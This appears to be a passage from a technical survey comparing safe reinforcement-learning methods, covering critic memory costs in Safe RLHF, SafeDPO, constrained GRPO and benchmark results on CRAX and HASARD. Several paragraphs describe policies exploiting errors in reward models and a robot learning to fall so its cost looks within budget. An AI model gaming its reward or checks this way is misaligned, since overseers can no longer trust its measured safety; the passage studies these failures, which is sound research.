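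*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports timings for a language model trained with PPO on eight A100 cards. A typical step took 582 seconds, including 160 to update the policy, 151 to update the critic and 38 to compute the critic's predictions. With a critic that was trained beforehand and then frozen, a step took 421 seconds and each card reserved 9.4 GB less memory. A cost critic that took as long as the original critic would add 189 seconds, or 32%, to the 582-second step, and scoring with the cost model would add more.

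### Sharing, adapters and offloading

A shared-trunk critic saves far more parameters in a language model than in a robot's smaller network. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the last layer outputs 4,096 numbers, so a second output head adds only 4,097 parameters, while a separate cost critic of the same size adds about 7 billion. The reward and cost errors still interfere with each other in the shared layers, as they do in a small network.

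A combined critic saves the same amount of memory but brings back target drift. The drift should be brief if the critic trains on the scores of complete answers.

Adapters reduce the memory much further. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a learner that keeps one base model in graphics memory and represents the other three networks as adapters with their own output layers. Suppose each adapter has 70 million parameters, or 1% of the model. Ordinary RLHF then needs about 16.4 GB and Safe RLHF about 17.6 GB, so the two cost networks add about 1.2 GB in total. Adapters save much less time than memory, because every network must still run the text through the whole base model. They may also limit how well a critic can fit its targets.

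Offloading moves data from the graphics cards to the computer's main memory. *RAST* (2025) assumes in its memory estimates that Adam's running averages are offloaded. If the precise copy of each parameter is offloaded too, 4 bytes per trained parameter remain on the cards, and the totals fall to 84 GB for ordinary RLHF and 126 GB for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF still needs 50% more memory on the cards, and moving the data back and forth takes time.

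### Learning safety from labelled pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the critic and the reward model altogether. It trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs by minimising −log σ(u), where

u = β[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give them. Training raises u, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

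*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds safety by editing the pairs. It keeps a pair as it is if the preferred answer is safe, swaps the two answers if only the other one is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It also replaces u with u − Δ whenever one answer is safe and the other is unsafe. The margin Δ keeps the training signal strong after the policy has learned the right order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the update at u = 3 is 0.05 without a margin and 0.999 with Δ = 10.

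Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective is also the best policy that never gives an unsafe answer, provided that the reference model gives safe answers some minimum probability for every prompt. A real model only approximates this policy. The table compares SafeDPO with Safe RLHF on 7-billion-parameter models. The memory figures come from the byte counts above, and the other results come from Kim and colleagues. XSTest is a benchmark of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them.

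| Measure | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Networks held during policy training | 2 | 6 |
| Memory before activations | 126 GB | 378 GB |
| Training time, including reward and cost models | 23 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| Safe answers, judged by people | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| Helpful answers, judged by people | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| Safe answers to unsafe XSTest prompts | 100% | 84.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused, fully or partly | 12.4% | 3.2% |

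SafeDPO was 25 times faster than Safe RLHF, but the cost networks account for only part of the difference. Kim and colleagues attribute most of it to Safe RLHF repeatedly generating and scoring new answers. Training the cost model took 19 minutes, about 3% of Safe RLHF's total time.

SafeDPO has no adjustable budget. Its target is always zero unsafe answers, whatever the margin. Safety stayed high for every margin from 0 to 20, while a margin of 50 made the answers less helpful. The refusals in XSTest are probably a result of this strict target. A developer who would accept a 2% rate of borderline answers in return for fewer refusals can't configure SafeDPO to allow it.

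SafeDPO also never trains on new answers from the policy. If training produces a kind of harmful answer that is missing from the data, nothing corrects it, whereas Safe RLHF would score the answer and discourage it. But training on new answers also lets a policy exploit errors in the models that score them. When Kim and colleagues evaluated Safe RLHF with a reward model very similar to the one it had trained on, it scored by far the highest for helpfulness. With a different reward model, it scored slightly below SafeDPO.

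Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, show that SafeDPO belongs to a larger family of losses, in which the margin is a fixed penalty for unsafe answers. SafeDPO's update strength can't exceed 1, so they choose a loss whose updates keep growing when the policy strongly favours an unsafe answer over a safe one. On models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, their method balanced safety and helpfulness better than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, as measured by a reward model and a cost model. The penalty still needed tuning, and of eight values between 5 and 50, 30 worked best on the smaller model. Values of 40 or more reduced both safety and helpfulness.

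Other direct methods bring back a budget but lose some of the simplicity. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps a cost limit and a multiplier, λ, but needs a reward model and a cost model to relabel the preference pairs whenever λ changes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

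### Comparing answers within a group

Constrained versions of the critic-free method GRPO keep both the budget and the fresh answers. They compare the rewards and costs of several answers to the same prompt. With a reward model, a cost model and a reference model, this takes 154 GB of memory at 7 billion parameters, less than half as much as Safe RLHF. If simple rules can compute the reward and the cost, it takes 126 GB. However, these methods require more generation, because the policy has to write a group of answers for every prompt.

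GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation within the group, so it matters whether the learner combines reward and cost and then standardises the result, or standardises each and then combines them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two orders. The table shows both for four invented answers, with reward and cost each weighted 0.5.

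| Answer | Reward | Cost | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | +1.17 | −0.20 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −1.43 | −0.38 |
| C | 6 | 0 | +0.65 | +0.51 |
| D | 4 | 0 | −0.39 | +0.07 |

Combining the rewards and costs before standardising them makes the unsafe answer A the best of the group. The rewards vary about five times as much as the costs, so they have about five times the influence even though the weights are equal. Changing one weight also changes the standard deviation of the combined signal, and so the influence of every other term. Standardising first avoids both problems, and the learner encourages answer C most. The result is no longer exactly the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, but the multiplier has a more predictable effect.

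The experiments compared both orders with PPO-Lagrangian. In the driving tests, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned a car's path, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. In the school mathematics tests, short answers earned reward, and correctness was one of the constraints.

| Test | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, real scenes: overall score | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
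| Driving, real scenes: no at-fault collision | 98.6% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Driving, synthetic scenes: overall score | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes: no at-fault collision | 89.5% | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters: correct | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters: correct | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters: correct | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

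Standardising first was better than combining first in every row. It gave more correct answers than PPO-Lagrangian with the two smaller models and about as many with the largest. But it had more at-fault collisions than PPO-Lagrangian in both driving tests, and none of the three learners met the 1% limit on collisions. A designer who cares mainly about collisions would have reason to accept the extra computing that a separate cost critic needs here.

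Group comparisons work especially poorly when violations are rare. If 1% of answers break a rule and each group has eight answers, about 92% of groups contain no violation. Every answer in such a group has the same cost, so the cost advantage is zero and raising the multiplier has no effect. A cost critic can still help in these groups, because it may predict a higher risk after some tokens than after others. Larger groups also help, but the policy must generate more answers.

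Girgis and colleagues computed their costs with rules and a driving simulator, so they needed no cost model. Harmful text is harder to define by rule, so constrained GRPO for a chatbot would usually keep the cost model and be affected by any errors in its scores. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the method to language models that make clinical decisions, with one limit for safety and another for the cost of diagnosis. It reports the safety levels the models reached, because the multiplier doesn't guarantee that they meet the safety limit.

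## Running a fair comparison and recognising failures

The CRAX benchmark provides the broadest recent comparison of constrained learners. Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven constrained methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three difficulty levels. Higher levels add hazards or tighten a limit. On Spider Lift, for example, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping two, three or four feet off the ground. They ran each method ten times in every setting, for 500 million steps each, and counted it as safe if its average final cost was below 25.

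The table also applies a looser limit of 30 to the published average costs. A method wins if it has the highest reward among those whose costs stayed below 25.

| Method | Cost critic | Safe settings (of 24) | Settings with a cost of at most 30 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 23 (96%) | 24 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Yes | 20 (83%) | 23 | 6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | Yes | 19 (79%) | 24 | 1 |
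| P3O | Yes | 17 (71%) | 24 | 8 |
| CRPO | Yes | 14 (58%) | 23 | 3 |
| PPOCost | No | 12 (50%) | 12 | 1 |
| Sauté PPO | No | 6 (25%) | 6 | 1 |
| Plain PPO | No | 3 (12%) | 3 | 2 |

The paper's appendix gives the size of the cost critic but doesn't list which on-policy methods have one. The second column follows from the update rules, since the first five methods all need a cost advantage.

These five methods rarely missed the limit by much, so small differences in cost decided some of the wins. At the first level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward of the constrained methods, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 counted as unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. One of P3O's eight wins came on the hardest version of Spider Lift, where its reward was 0.1, compared with 15.6 for plain PPO. Plain PPO, which ignores the cost limit, still met it in three settings, so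 those settings are weak tests of how well a method handles constraints. Half of Sauté PPO's safe results came from them.

PPOCost and Sauté PPO missed by much more, with costs of at least 33 whenever they failed. This is weak evidence against single-network designs. PPOCost used a fixed penalty weight of 1 everywhere and did not take the budget as an input. At the first level, that weight was too high for Humanoid Velocity, where the cost was 1.0, and too low for Point Push, where the cost was 150.8. Tomilin and colleagues did not vary PPOCost's weight, although they varied the safety settings of every other constrained method except CRPO.

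Sauté PPO's results depended heavily on the discount factor for its budget. On Point Goal, the default of 0.99 led to a cost of 93.6. Raising it to 0.999 cut the cost to 0.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −0.6. Sootla and colleagues used a factor of 1.

Settings unrelated to safety also affected the ranking. In a test on Point Push, narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this setting, got a reward of 50.3 with its default settings. The main comparison used 0.3, so FOCOPS's lead on this task may be due to PPO's clipping range.

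### Violations during training and off-policy results

Final costs also hide what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured the average overshoot as a share of the budget:

average over training of max(J_c − d, 0)/d

Four methods with cost critics were compared on the first level of each task, and none exceeded the budget on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway. P3O had the largest overshoot on five of the other six tasks. On Humanoid Velocity it exceeded the budget by more than 25 on average, although its final cost was 19.3. The PID multiplier led to less overshoot than the ordinary one wherever either method went over budget. Overshoot matters most for a robot that learns outside a simulator.

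The off-policy comparison covers four first-level tasks. SAC-Lagrangian, with a pair of cost critics, met the budget on all four. Its reward on Humanoid Height was 4,988, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher reward on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, where SAC-Lagrangian left most of its budget unused, with costs of only 5.4 and 0.4. Tomilin and colleagues didn't test SAC with a combined critic.

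### How many runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same program can end very differently if they start from different random numbers, called seeds. Tomilin and colleagues ran every method with 20 seeds on the eight first-level tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average score. The interval extended about 90% of the average to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

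A small number of runs can also agree by chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. In the sweep of safety settings, which used three seeds, P3O earned 31.4 on the reaching task with its default settings. In the main comparison, it earned 98.6 over ten seeds with the same listed settings. Either the three runs were unlucky or the two experiments differed in some unlisted way.

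The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference that would change the designer's choice. Suppose the standard deviation of reward across runs is 20% of the average. At the usual 5% significance level, detecting a 10% difference in average reward with a probability of 80% takes about 64 runs of each design, while detecting a 20% difference takes about 17 of each.

The average cost can also be within budget even when many individual runs exceed it. In one test by Spoor and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7, against a limit of 25. If the costs follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of such runs would exceed the limit. A designer who will deploy a single trained policy should therefore report the share of runs within budget.

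Spoor and colleagues also recommend testing each task at several cost limits, because the best multiplier rule can change with the limit. They suggest at least one limit where reward rises steeply with cost and one where it rises slowly. For their circle task, these limits are 20 and 150.

### A different ranking on HASARD

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared several of the same methods on HASARD, a benchmark of six first-person game tasks that the agent plays from camera images. Each task has three levels. The cost budget is 5 for three of the tasks and 50 for the others. The table shows the number of settings in which each method's published average cost met the budget, and the number in which it was at most 20% over.

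| Method | Within budget (of 18) | At most 20% over |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SDLA | 18 | 18 |
| PPOCost | 11 | 11 |
| P3O | 10 | 12 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 9 | 18 |
| Sauté PPO | 7 | 7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 17 |

By the strict count, PPOCost is much safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which reverses the CRAX result. But PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ until the average cost equals the budget, so its final cost is likely to land slightly above or below it. A strict count therefore favours methods that stay well below the budget, including those that do so by doing nothing. On the two harder levels of the Remedy Rush task, PPOCost had a cost of at most 0.03 but a reward of only 0.01, while plain PPO had a reward of more than 50.

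PPO-SDLA, the method of Yu and colleagues, recomputes the multiplier from every batch instead of adjusting the old one:

λ = β(C_mean + C_weighted − d)

C_mean is the average episode cost, and C_weighted is an average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. The learner keeps λ between 0 and 10 and uses β = 0.1. If every episode has a cost of 20 and the budget is 25, λ is 0.1 × (20 + 20 − 25) = 1.5. When all episodes have the same cost, the penalty begins once that cost exceeds half the budget, which helps explain why PPO-SDLA's costs were often well below the limit.

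PPO-SDLA and PPO-Lagrangian both have separate reward and cost critics, so the difference in their results isn't evidence about critics. Yu and colleagues also compared them on a four-legged walking task, where PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost budget in 38.7% of updates and PPO-SDLA in 6.7%. A new multiplier rule can therefore change safety substantially even if the learner keeps both critics.

The HASARD comparison also used uneven sets of runs, with five new runs per setting for PPO-SDLA and three archived ones for most of the other methods. On the first level of the Armament Burden task, PPO-SDLA earned a reward of 19.46, twice as much as plain PPO. Plain PPO has no constraint, so it could have learned the same policy. The penalty may have helped PPO-SDLA explore, or the new and archived runs may have differed in some other way.

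### One mismatch on a humanoid robot

Yardımcı measured a 3.5-fold advantage for separate critics on a humanoid robot, a result that shows how much a single mismatch can distort a comparison. In the original test, with the robot standing, the policy reached a target in an average of 6.5 simulation steps with two critics and 22.6 with one.

The single-critic policy had also learned to move the robot's fingers, which it did for 18,838 of its 20,000 training iterations, but the test held the fingers open for every policy. When Yardımcı let the single-critic policy move the fingers and changed nothing else, its average time fell to 8.3 steps and the ratio to 1.3. This correction removed 89% of the original 16.1-step gap. After it, the two policies reached almost the same number of targets per 1,000 steps when the robot was walking, 13.3 with one critic and 13.7 with two.

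The remaining gap still has several possible causes:

- The single-critic policy finished its training standing still, while the two-critic policy finished by practising at walking speeds of up to 0.6 metres per second.
- The two programs used different reward weights.
- The single-critic program combined the walking and arm advantages into one policy update, while the other program updated the two parts separately.
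- The test replaced the single-critic policy's walking controller with the one from the two-critic run.

Each design also had only one training run. Yardımcı specifies a controlled experiment but has not yet run it. The two critics predicted rewards for walking and for arm movement, so even a controlled experiment wouldn't directly show whether reward and safety cost need separate critics.

### An experiment that isolates the critic

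A designer can compare the two designs by writing one program that can switch between two critics and a combined critic. *Why Dedicated Critics* makes this comparison directly, but the designer still needs to test both designs on the intended task.

Both versions should use the same policy update, discount factor and GAE weight. With two critics, the program should calculate A_r − λA_c and then standardise the result once, as it would with a combined critic. Standardising the two advantages separately would change the weight on cost. Each network should have its own optimiser and gradient clipping, so that a large cost error can't shrink the policy's update.

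Before training, the designer can check the code on one batch by replacing the combined critic's predictions with V_r − λV_c, calculated from the two separate critics. GAE is linear in rewards and values, so both versions must then give the same advantages, apart from rounding. A larger difference means that the versions differ in something besides the critic.

The multiplier needs more care, because each learner's costs affect its own λ. Three conditions separate the possible causes:

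| Multiplier | Likely reason for a gap between the designs |
|---|---|
| Constant | One design's critic fits its targets better |
| Replayed from a recorded run | Target drift, if the gap is larger than with a constant λ |
| Adjusted by each learner | Feedback between the critic and λ, if the gap grows further |

In the replayed condition, both designs receive the same sequence of multipliers λ, whatever costs they produce. The designer should run this condition once with a sequence recorded from each design, since a slowly changing λ is easier for a combined critic to follow. In the third condition, both designs use the same update rule, but the designer should tune its step size separately for each, because a step size chosen for separate critics could make a combined critic look worse than it is.

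A combined critic must be larger than each separate critic to match their total number of parameters. For the robot with 60 observations, two critics, each with two layers of 64 units, have 16,258 parameters in total. One combined critic with two layers of 100 units has 16,301. The designer should also test a combined critic of the original size, because saving parameters is one of the main reasons to choose this design.

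Yu and colleagues' test of their multiplier rule is a good example of matching. They compared it with a simpler rule that applies a penalty when the cost exceeds half the budget. They doubled β in the simpler rule so that both penalties would start at the same point and grow at the same rate if all episodes had the same cost. The simpler rule exceeded the budget in 24.8% of updates, compared with 6.7% for theirs.

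Equal tuning effort means trying the same number of settings for each design, over the same ranges, and choosing among them by the same rule. The final runs should use new seeds, because the best of many settings will have scored well partly by luck. If the designer tries 20 settings of each design with three seeds, then runs each design 17 times under each of the three multiplier conditions, the total is 222 runs. These would take about two days on one H100 graphics processor if each run took 13 minutes, as plain PPO did on CRAX's reaching task. The cost critic would add some time, which the designer should measure in a separate timing test.

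The task also needs a budget that affects behaviour. If plain PPO already meets the budget, the designer should lower it or choose another task.

### Five common failures

A failed run can look like evidence against a design when the cause is a setting or a programming error. The table lists five failures to rule out first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost swings around the budget | λ reacts too late, or a combined critic lags behind λ | Hold λ constant and see whether the swings stop | Add a proportional term, lower the step size, or separate the critics |
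| The critic's loss jumps when λ changes | Target drift | Recalculate the loss on the same batch with the old λ | Separate the critics, change λ more slowly, or train the critic longer after each change |
| The cost critic always predicts zero | Violations are rare, or the program doesn't pass costs to the critic | Compare predicted and recorded costs just before violations | Fix the data, use larger batches, or replay violations more often |
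| The policy stands still | The penalty is too high, or the policy has stopped exploring | Continue training from a saved copy with λ = 0 | Limit λ, encourage exploration, or start with an easier task |
| The policy ends episodes on purpose | Continuing has a negative value after the penalty | Plot episode length and cost per 1,000 steps | Penalise early endings or correct the reward |

Some apparent swings in cost are only sampling noise. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30 and each batch contains 20 episodes, the batch average has a standard error of 6.7. A policy with a true average of 25 will then often produce batch averages from 12 to 38. The designer should evaluate one saved policy on several hundred episodes before changing the multiplier rule.

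Target drift can raise a combined critic's loss sharply. If λ rises by 0.2 in a state with an expected future cost of 10, the target shifts by 2, and a previously exact prediction now has a squared error of 4. If the loss of separate critics jumps as soon as λ changes, before the policy does, the program is probably passing the penalised reward to the reward critic by mistake.

A low loss doesn't show that a cost critic has learned anything. If one isolated violation with a cost of 1 occurs every 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, a critic that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only about 0.05. Explained variance is a better measure. It is 1 minus the ratio of the error variance to the target variance, so it is zero for any constant prediction and 1 for a perfect one. However, if the policy no longer causes any violations, zero is the correct prediction.

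CRAX includes a clear case of a policy that does almost nothing. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 0.0 and a cost of 1.4, against a budget of 25. The policy may have stopped exploring after an early period of high penalties. A high penalty probably isn't still keeping it inactive, because λ should fall to zero when the cost is so far below the budget.

In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, starting with easier levels improved results on Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height but not on Point Goal. Starting from a policy trained without constraints also helped on Walker Pathway, but on the reaching task every method except FOCOPS then exceeded the budget.

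Ending episodes early can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose a walking robot receives a reward of 0.3 per step and has an average cost of 0.1 per step. With a cost multiplier of λ = 5, the penalised reward is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted return from walking for a long time is −20. Falling over ends the episode with a value of zero, so the robot learns to fall. If it falls after 200 steps, its total cost is 20, which is within a budget of 25, but a full episode of 1,000 steps at the same rate would have a total cost of 100.

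Separate critics don't prevent this, because they produce the same combined advantage. A final reward below −20 would remove the incentive in this example. Walker Pathway instead adds a cost when the robot falls, and that cost also counts towards the budget.
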